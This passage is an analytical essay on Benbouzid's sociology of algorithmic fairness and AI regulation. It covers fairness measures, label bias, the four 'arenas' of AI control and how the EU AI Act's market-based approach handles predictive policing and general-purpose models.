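Later researchers tried to define similarity through causes. Matt Kusner and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute in London called a decision fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different demographic group. To apply this test, a data scientist draws a diagram with arrows from each cause to its effects, and needs a theory of discrimination to know where the arrows go. If an employer's software rejects a woman because of a career gap she spent raising children, the data scientist has to decide whether the path from sex to career gap to rejection is discriminatory. Benbouzid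 sees the approach as a return to expert knowledge, which machine learning was supposed to replace with large amounts of data.

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu objected in 2020 to treating sex or race like a drug that a trial can swap for a placebo. A person's race is closely connected to where they live, how others treat them and much else, so there may be no version of the same person who differs only in race. They proposed "constitutive diagrams" to show which social relations make a category what it is. Benbouzid welcomes this as a further step towards interpretation, but he concedes it is still realist, because it assumes the relations exist before anyone draws them.

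Benbouzid's evidence shows that realist and interpretive approaches exist side by side in FairML. It does not show that one is replacing the other, although he writes that the field is "progressively" turning its back on realism. The order of these steps, which seem to lead steadily away from realism, is partly his own. He presents Dwork's proposal as a response to the problem named in the paper on gerrymandering, but the proposal came six years before that paper and four years before the COMPAS dispute. In the caption to his diagram of the controversy, he admits that the diagram does not follow the order in which the measures appeared.

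He ends with a kind of objectivity that Daston and her fellow historian Peter Galison call trained judgement, in which experts use their experience openly instead of leaving everything to a mechanical procedure. He writes that an ethically acceptable algorithm can only be "reasonably partial". He gives no test for telling reasonable from unreasonable partiality, though a court or a rejected applicant would need one.

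### The statisticians' answers

The article closes *Équité en apprentissage automatique* (2022), a dossier that Benbouzid edited for *Statistique et Société*, the magazine of the French Statistical Society. Benbouzid (2022) explains in *Introduction au dossier « Équité en apprentissage automatique »* that the dossier grew out of a two-day workshop he organised with Ruta Binkytė-Sadauskienė at aivancity in 2021. He chose contributions that looked at the field's methods and law from a distance, and added an introductory article by the statistician Gilbert Saporta.

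In *Équité, explicabilité, paradoxes et biais*, Saporta separates fairness from explainability. Someone can understand how an algorithm works without knowing whether it is fair, because fairness concerns how its effects differ between groups. He cites a count of more than twenty fairness measures and attributes much of the bias in algorithms to earlier human decisions recorded in the training data. He also maintains that nobody can expect algorithms to correct inequalities. Benbouzid replies that the field disputes this very point, since its leading researchers see AI as an opportunity to deal with discrimination better.

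Philippe Besse, a statistician at the University of Toulouse, used a small practice dataset on bank loans to examine how developers could comply with the AI Act, then still a draft. By Benbouzid's account, he found the text far from clear on fairness and more protective of those who sell AI systems than of citizens. Arthur Charpentier and Laurence Barry wrote about insurance, which depends on classifying people by risk, so any statistical distinction can look like an injustice. They argued that more personalised prices worsen old biases and make them harder to contest. In a summary of related research, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute adds the complaint that insurers use variables such as sex and credit scores, which correlate with risk without truly causing it. Limiting models to causal variables would probably be unworkable.

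Besse, Charpentier and Barry start from a practical problem, such as a loan or an insurance premium, and ask what a statistician can measure and change. Benbouzid asks how having to choose a measure changes statistics as a science. His approach explains why the experts disagree, but a calculation like Besse's would be more useful to a bank that wanted to know how far two measures diverge on its own loans.

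### What the labels measure

The most serious objection to Benbouzid's thesis concerns labels, the recorded outcomes against which developers check predictions. Calculating precision, hit rates and false-positive rates requires knowing who reoffended, but the label is usually a new arrest or conviction. If police catch reoffenders from one group more often than those from another, all three measures will be wrong, and an audit could approve an unfair system. Statistical parity avoids this problem because it compares only the decisions, but the other group measures depend on a claim about what happened. *État de l'art : L'équité algorithmique* (2023), a French survey of the field, treats defining variables as a difficult problem, separate from the conflict between measures.

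In *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023), Tal, a philosopher at McGill University, shows that labels can be perfectly accurate and still be the wrong ones to predict. Tal describes software from the 1990s that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could decide whom to admit. A program trained on the same data learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. The records were correct, but fewer asthmatics died because doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and often sent them straight to intensive care. Hospitals that followed the prediction would have given asthmatics lower priority and put them in danger.

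The doctors wanted to know who would be most likely to die if everyone received the same care. Records cannot show this, because patients did not all receive the same care. Tal calls the gap between the recorded outcome and the one that matters to decision makers "target specification bias". Better record-keeping cannot remove this bias, so software that matches every label may still be inaccurate.

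Tal's remedy comes from metrology, the science of measurement. The official definition of the second refers to a caesium atom free of all outside influence. No laboratory can produce one, so metrologists estimate how far each atomic clock departs from the definition and include the uncertainty when they calibrate other clocks against it. Tal likewise wants developers to define the outcome that matters, including what equal treatment would involve, and then estimate how far the labels fall short of it. For reoffending, that outcome might be whether a person would commit another crime if police watched every group equally closely.

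Tal published this two months after the FAccT conference, so Benbouzid could not have replied to it there. Benbouzid's text does give part of an answer, which is that choosing an imaginary situation as the standard is a choice about values. Tal agrees that fairness belongs in the definition. But once a definition is settled, an estimate can be closer to it or further away, and Benbouzid does not explain what would make a fairness-conscious prediction wrong. The second, as a unit of time, is also a convention, and physicists measure it extremely well. Benbouzid's evidence supports a narrower thesis than his title: FairML researchers have stopped assuming that recorded labels are the truth, but they have not given up measuring.

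*Fairness and Randomness in Machine Learning* (Derr and Williamson, 2024) supports the same view from the foundations of probability. The main group measures of fairness all require some form of statistical independence from group membership. In the standard theory, independence is only a formal relation between probabilities. Derr and Williamson prefer the older theory of Richard von Mises, who defined probability as the frequency of an event in an endless series of observations. For von Mises, a series is random if selecting part of it by a rule fixed in advance does not change that frequency.

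If the rule selects the members of a group, randomness is the same as fairness. Flags that are random with respect to sex, for example, are as frequent among women as in the whole population. Only a constant series can be random with respect to every possible rule, so "perfectly fair" data would be useless for prediction. Someone must choose which groups to protect, and Derr and Williamson call this an ethical choice, as Benbouzid would. But they favour von Mises's theory, and call it "scientific", because it describes observable frequencies, whereas Benbouzid links becoming scientific with giving up realism. They leave open how to handle approximate fairness, which developers normally have to work with because the rates in two real groups seldom match exactly.

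## Mapping the conflict over how to control AI

Benbouzid was interested in the law on prediction before he studied fairness. aivancity lists a 2015 piece for *Le Monde diplomatique* on rethinking law in an age of mass surveillance and a 2019 book chapter on the legal regulation of predictive policing. He has worked on the subject mainly with others, above all Dominique Cardon, a sociologist at Sciences Po in Paris who studies how algorithms sort and rank information online.

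Benbouzid and Cardon have edited two issues of *Réseaux*, a French journal on communication and technology. The first, in 2018, was about predictive machines. Benbouzid contributed a French version of his argument that PredPol served to manage patrols. Cardon and two colleagues contributed a history of how neural networks, which learn from examples, overtook AI built on explicit rules. That history matters for regulation because regulators can't simply read the rules a neural network has learned and have to test them instead.

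The second issue was about controlling AI. In their call for papers, *La gouvernance de l'Intelligence Artificielle*, Benbouzid and Cardon (2021) asked which forms of regulation were emerging, on what scale, and what was at stake legally and economically. They also asked how engineers try to make machines fair, explainable and therefore acceptable. Lastly, they asked what alternatives critical movements propose, why they protest and what means of action they have.

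The editors defined control broadly, to include quality standards, the work of professional ethicists, protest art and outright bans. Contributors had to base their articles on fieldwork or a stated body of documents. This condition suited a subject in which, the editors observed, much of the discussion consists of vague forecasts and anticipated risks. Proposals were due on 29 March 2021. Three weeks later the European Commission published its draft of the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence, so contributors could study the law while politicians were still negotiating it.

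### Four arenas

Benbouzid and two legal specialists, Yannick Meneceur and Nathalie Smuha, wrote "Quatre nuances de régulation de l'intelligence artificielle" ("Four shades of AI regulation") for the issue, which came out in 2022. Meneceur had worked on digital policy at the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg, and wrote the chapter on its approach in *Un droit de l'intelligence artificielle* (2023). Smuha, of KU Leuven in Belgium, had coordinated the Commission's expert group on AI, whose ethical guidelines shaped the Act. She later wrote *An Introduction to the Law, Ethics, and Policy of Artificial Intelligence*.

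The three divide the conflict into four arenas, which differ in what people see as the danger and what they mean by control. In the first, people fear a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, and see control as the problem of aligning it with human values. The article places existential risk in this arena.

In *Robots vs algorithmes*, Crépel and Cardon (2022) studied how the media covered such fears alongside criticism of algorithms already in use. They treat a 2015 open letter signed by Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking, Steve Wozniak and Noam Chomsky as a milestone in the revival of these fears. They describe it as a warning of existential risks, although the well-known letter that all four men signed that year made a narrower demand for a ban on autonomous weapons.

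The second arena consists of researchers who want to certify machines by technical means. They worry about faults that a test can reveal, such as unequal error rates, and propose to control machines by measuring and correcting these faults. FairML is the clearest example.

In the third arena, lawyers, human rights associations and others defend fundamental rights. They worry that a company or public authority will use AI to treat people unequally, watch them or deny them a hearing, which can happen even when the system passes every technical test. They want rules that people can enforce against whoever uses the system, and sometimes a ban. The treaty on AI, human rights and democracy that the Council of Europe adopted in 2024 belongs to this arena.

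The fourth arena is the European market, where AI is a product that may be unsafe and control means setting the conditions under which a company may sell it.

People in each arena would respond differently to a program that ranks job applicants. Those in the first would pay it little attention because it has no prospect of escaping human control. A researcher in the second would compare its errors for men and women. A rights lawyer would ask whether rejected applicants can find out why and challenge the decision, while a market regulator would ask whether the manufacturer has done the required checks and kept the paperwork. All four could say they want "safe AI" and still disagree about what that requires, so the map is useful for understanding debates on regulation.

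Two of the three authors had first-hand experience of the third and fourth arenas. None came from research on superintelligence, so the map is likely to be most reliable in the areas where they had worked.

### The market as the foundation of the AI Act

The same trio presented a more pointed argument on 13 October 2022 at the École des hautes études en sciences sociales (EHESS), a Paris school of social science. The title of their talk, listed in EHESS's *L'IA au prisme des sciences humaines et sociales* (2022), describes the AI Act as installing the market as the "dogmatic basis" of control over AI. "Dogmatic" here probably refers to the founding beliefs that a legal order takes for granted. The French jurist Alain Supiot, whose book on governance by numbers Benbouzid reviewed in 2016, uses the word in this sense. On that reading, European lawmakers started from the market and had to fit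 everything else into it, including rights.

The talk concerned a draft of the Act. The final version came into force on 1 August 2024, and much of it supports the trio. Ho-Dac (2024), in *Premier décryptage du règlement européen sur l'intelligence artificielle (AI Act)*, shows that the Act's main method comes from European product safety law. Before a company can sell a "high-risk" system, it must show that the system meets a list of essential requirements, usually by following technical standards. Authorities monitor the product once it is on the market. High-risk systems include safety components of products that already need an outside inspection, and 25 uses in eight areas such as employment, education, policing and migration.

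The company may also take its own system out of the high-risk category if it judges that the system poses no significant risk, though Ho-Dac doubts that lawmakers should have allowed this. People who believe a system has broken the rules can complain to a market surveillance authority, but the Act leaves compensation to other laws. The Commission had proposed a directive on liability for AI, but withdrew it in 2025. In November of that year, it also proposed postponing the high-risk duties, due to apply from August 2026, because the technical standards were not ready. This proposal fits the trio's thesis well, because it would make people wait for protection until industry has its standards.

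Other parts of the Act fit it less well. Ho-Dac notes that the Act's concept of risk goes beyond health and safety, the usual concerns of product law, to cover fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Act also bans eight practices, including social scoring and some kinds of crime prediction, because they conflict with values such as human dignity and freedom. Companies cannot make a banned practice legal through testing or paperwork. She adds that all the bans come with conditions, that exceptions often weaken them, and that companies have to judge whether a ban applies to them.

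The rule in the Act closest to Benbouzid's own research is the ban on using AI to predict that someone will commit a crime when the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban has applied since February 2025 and was not in the Commission's 2021 draft. Software may still support a human assessment that is already based on objective facts linked to a crime. The ban is among the least market-based rules in the Act. Most of the Act rests legally on the Union's power to regulate its internal market, but where the ban restricts the police, its legal basis, according to the preamble, is the power to protect personal data.

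The ban would not have stopped PredPol, which predicted where crimes would happen, on a map of 150-metre squares, rather than who would commit them. The high-risk entry on predicting offences also concerns individuals. A police force could buy a similar product today and largely avoid the Act, although the harms that critics found in PredPol fell on whole neighbourhoods. The trio's argument helps to explain this gap, because product law deals with what a particular system does to the person it assesses, and PredPol's maps did not assess individuals.

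### Whether the map still fits

The four arenas were easier to tell apart in 2022 than they are now. By 2024, government ministers had taken up the fear of catastrophe. Pajot (2024), writing for the French institute of international relations (Ifri), observed that stories about human extinction, limitless science and national decline were shaping both the development of AI and the first attempts to regulate it.

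It also entered the AI Act. Late in the negotiations, after ChatGPT became popular, lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risks", meaning risks to society and not just to the rights of individuals. The law presumes that a model may have such risks if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it, though the developer can contest this. Developers have to test these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The preamble mentions models that copy themselves and problems of control related to "alignment with human intent".

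These rules take their idea of danger from the first arena, their tests from the second, and their enforcement power from European market law. The map no longer fits if it is meant to show separate groups of people. The overlap is not entirely new, since Musk helped found OpenAI in the same year he signed the open letter.

The map is still useful, however, for distinguishing views of danger and control that are expressed in the same vocabulary. Under the Act, a company that has tested its model and reduced the risks may sell it in Europe, however capable it is. The signatories of the *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 reject this approach. They want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. The law firm DDG points out that this goes far beyond the Act. In its analysis, such a ban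 would require an independent scientific body to check that advanced systems are controllable, public approval through a citizens' consultation or a mandate from the legislature, and control over the computing power used for training. Both the Act and the signatories refer to systemic or catastrophic risk, but the signatories want permission to depend on proof of safety, while the Act allows sales under supervision.

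Christophe Dubois, a sociologist at the University of Liège, is more suspicious of the shared vocabulary. In *Quelques perspectives sociologiques sur l'IA*, his evidence to a committee of the Belgian parliament, Dubois (2026) argued that large technology companies have taken over the controversy about AI. Makers of a disputed technology usually deny that it is dangerous, as they did with nuclear energy and genetically modified crops. OpenAI instead held back its GPT-2 model in 2019 because of possible misuse, and released GPT-4 in 2023 with a document about its dangers. Drawing on Crépel and Cardon, Dubois says that dramatic promises and threats attract attention and investment. Meanwhile, the public hears less about badly paid data workers, mining, and the water and energy that AI consumes.

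Dubois gives a good reason to ask who gains from a warning, but a company can profit from a warning that is true. Whether a model is dangerous depends on what it can do, not on the motives of the people who announce the danger. His argument is stronger as a complaint about which problems get attention, because public debate has limited room and the people who label training data have no press office to publicize theirs.

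Proposals about who should own AI are harder to place on the map. Il Foglio's *Everyone wants to control AI. But nobody really knows how* (2026) lists ethical principles, competition law, civil liability, public shareholdings and the redistribution of profits among the current ideas. It reports that OpenAI is said to have offered 5 per cent of its capital to the US government and called on other large companies to do the same. Ethics, liability and competition law could each fit into one of the four arenas, but public ownership could not easily, because its supporters may think the product perfectly safe and still object to a few companies keeping the gains. A map drawn today would probably need a fifth arena for the distribution of wealth and economic power.

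### Criticising the critics

Notices of talks give only an outline of Benbouzid's more recent work on AI. After his 2024 talk on the political sociology of AI, the clearest sign of his direction is a talk he gave in Dubois's digital sociology course at Liège. According to *The discourse on AI and students' use of ChatGPT*, an undated notice from JUST-AI, a research centre at the university, he presented a "critique of the critiques" of AI and invited students to question the prevailing accounts of it. This continues the method of "Quatre nuances", which studies AI's critics as well as its makers.

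The next day he presented continuing research on how students use generative AI and the difficulties this creates for teaching. The notice includes no findings. The work is a change for him because it focuses on a system's everyday users. In his research on PredPol, he had learned much less about the officers who drove to the marked squares.
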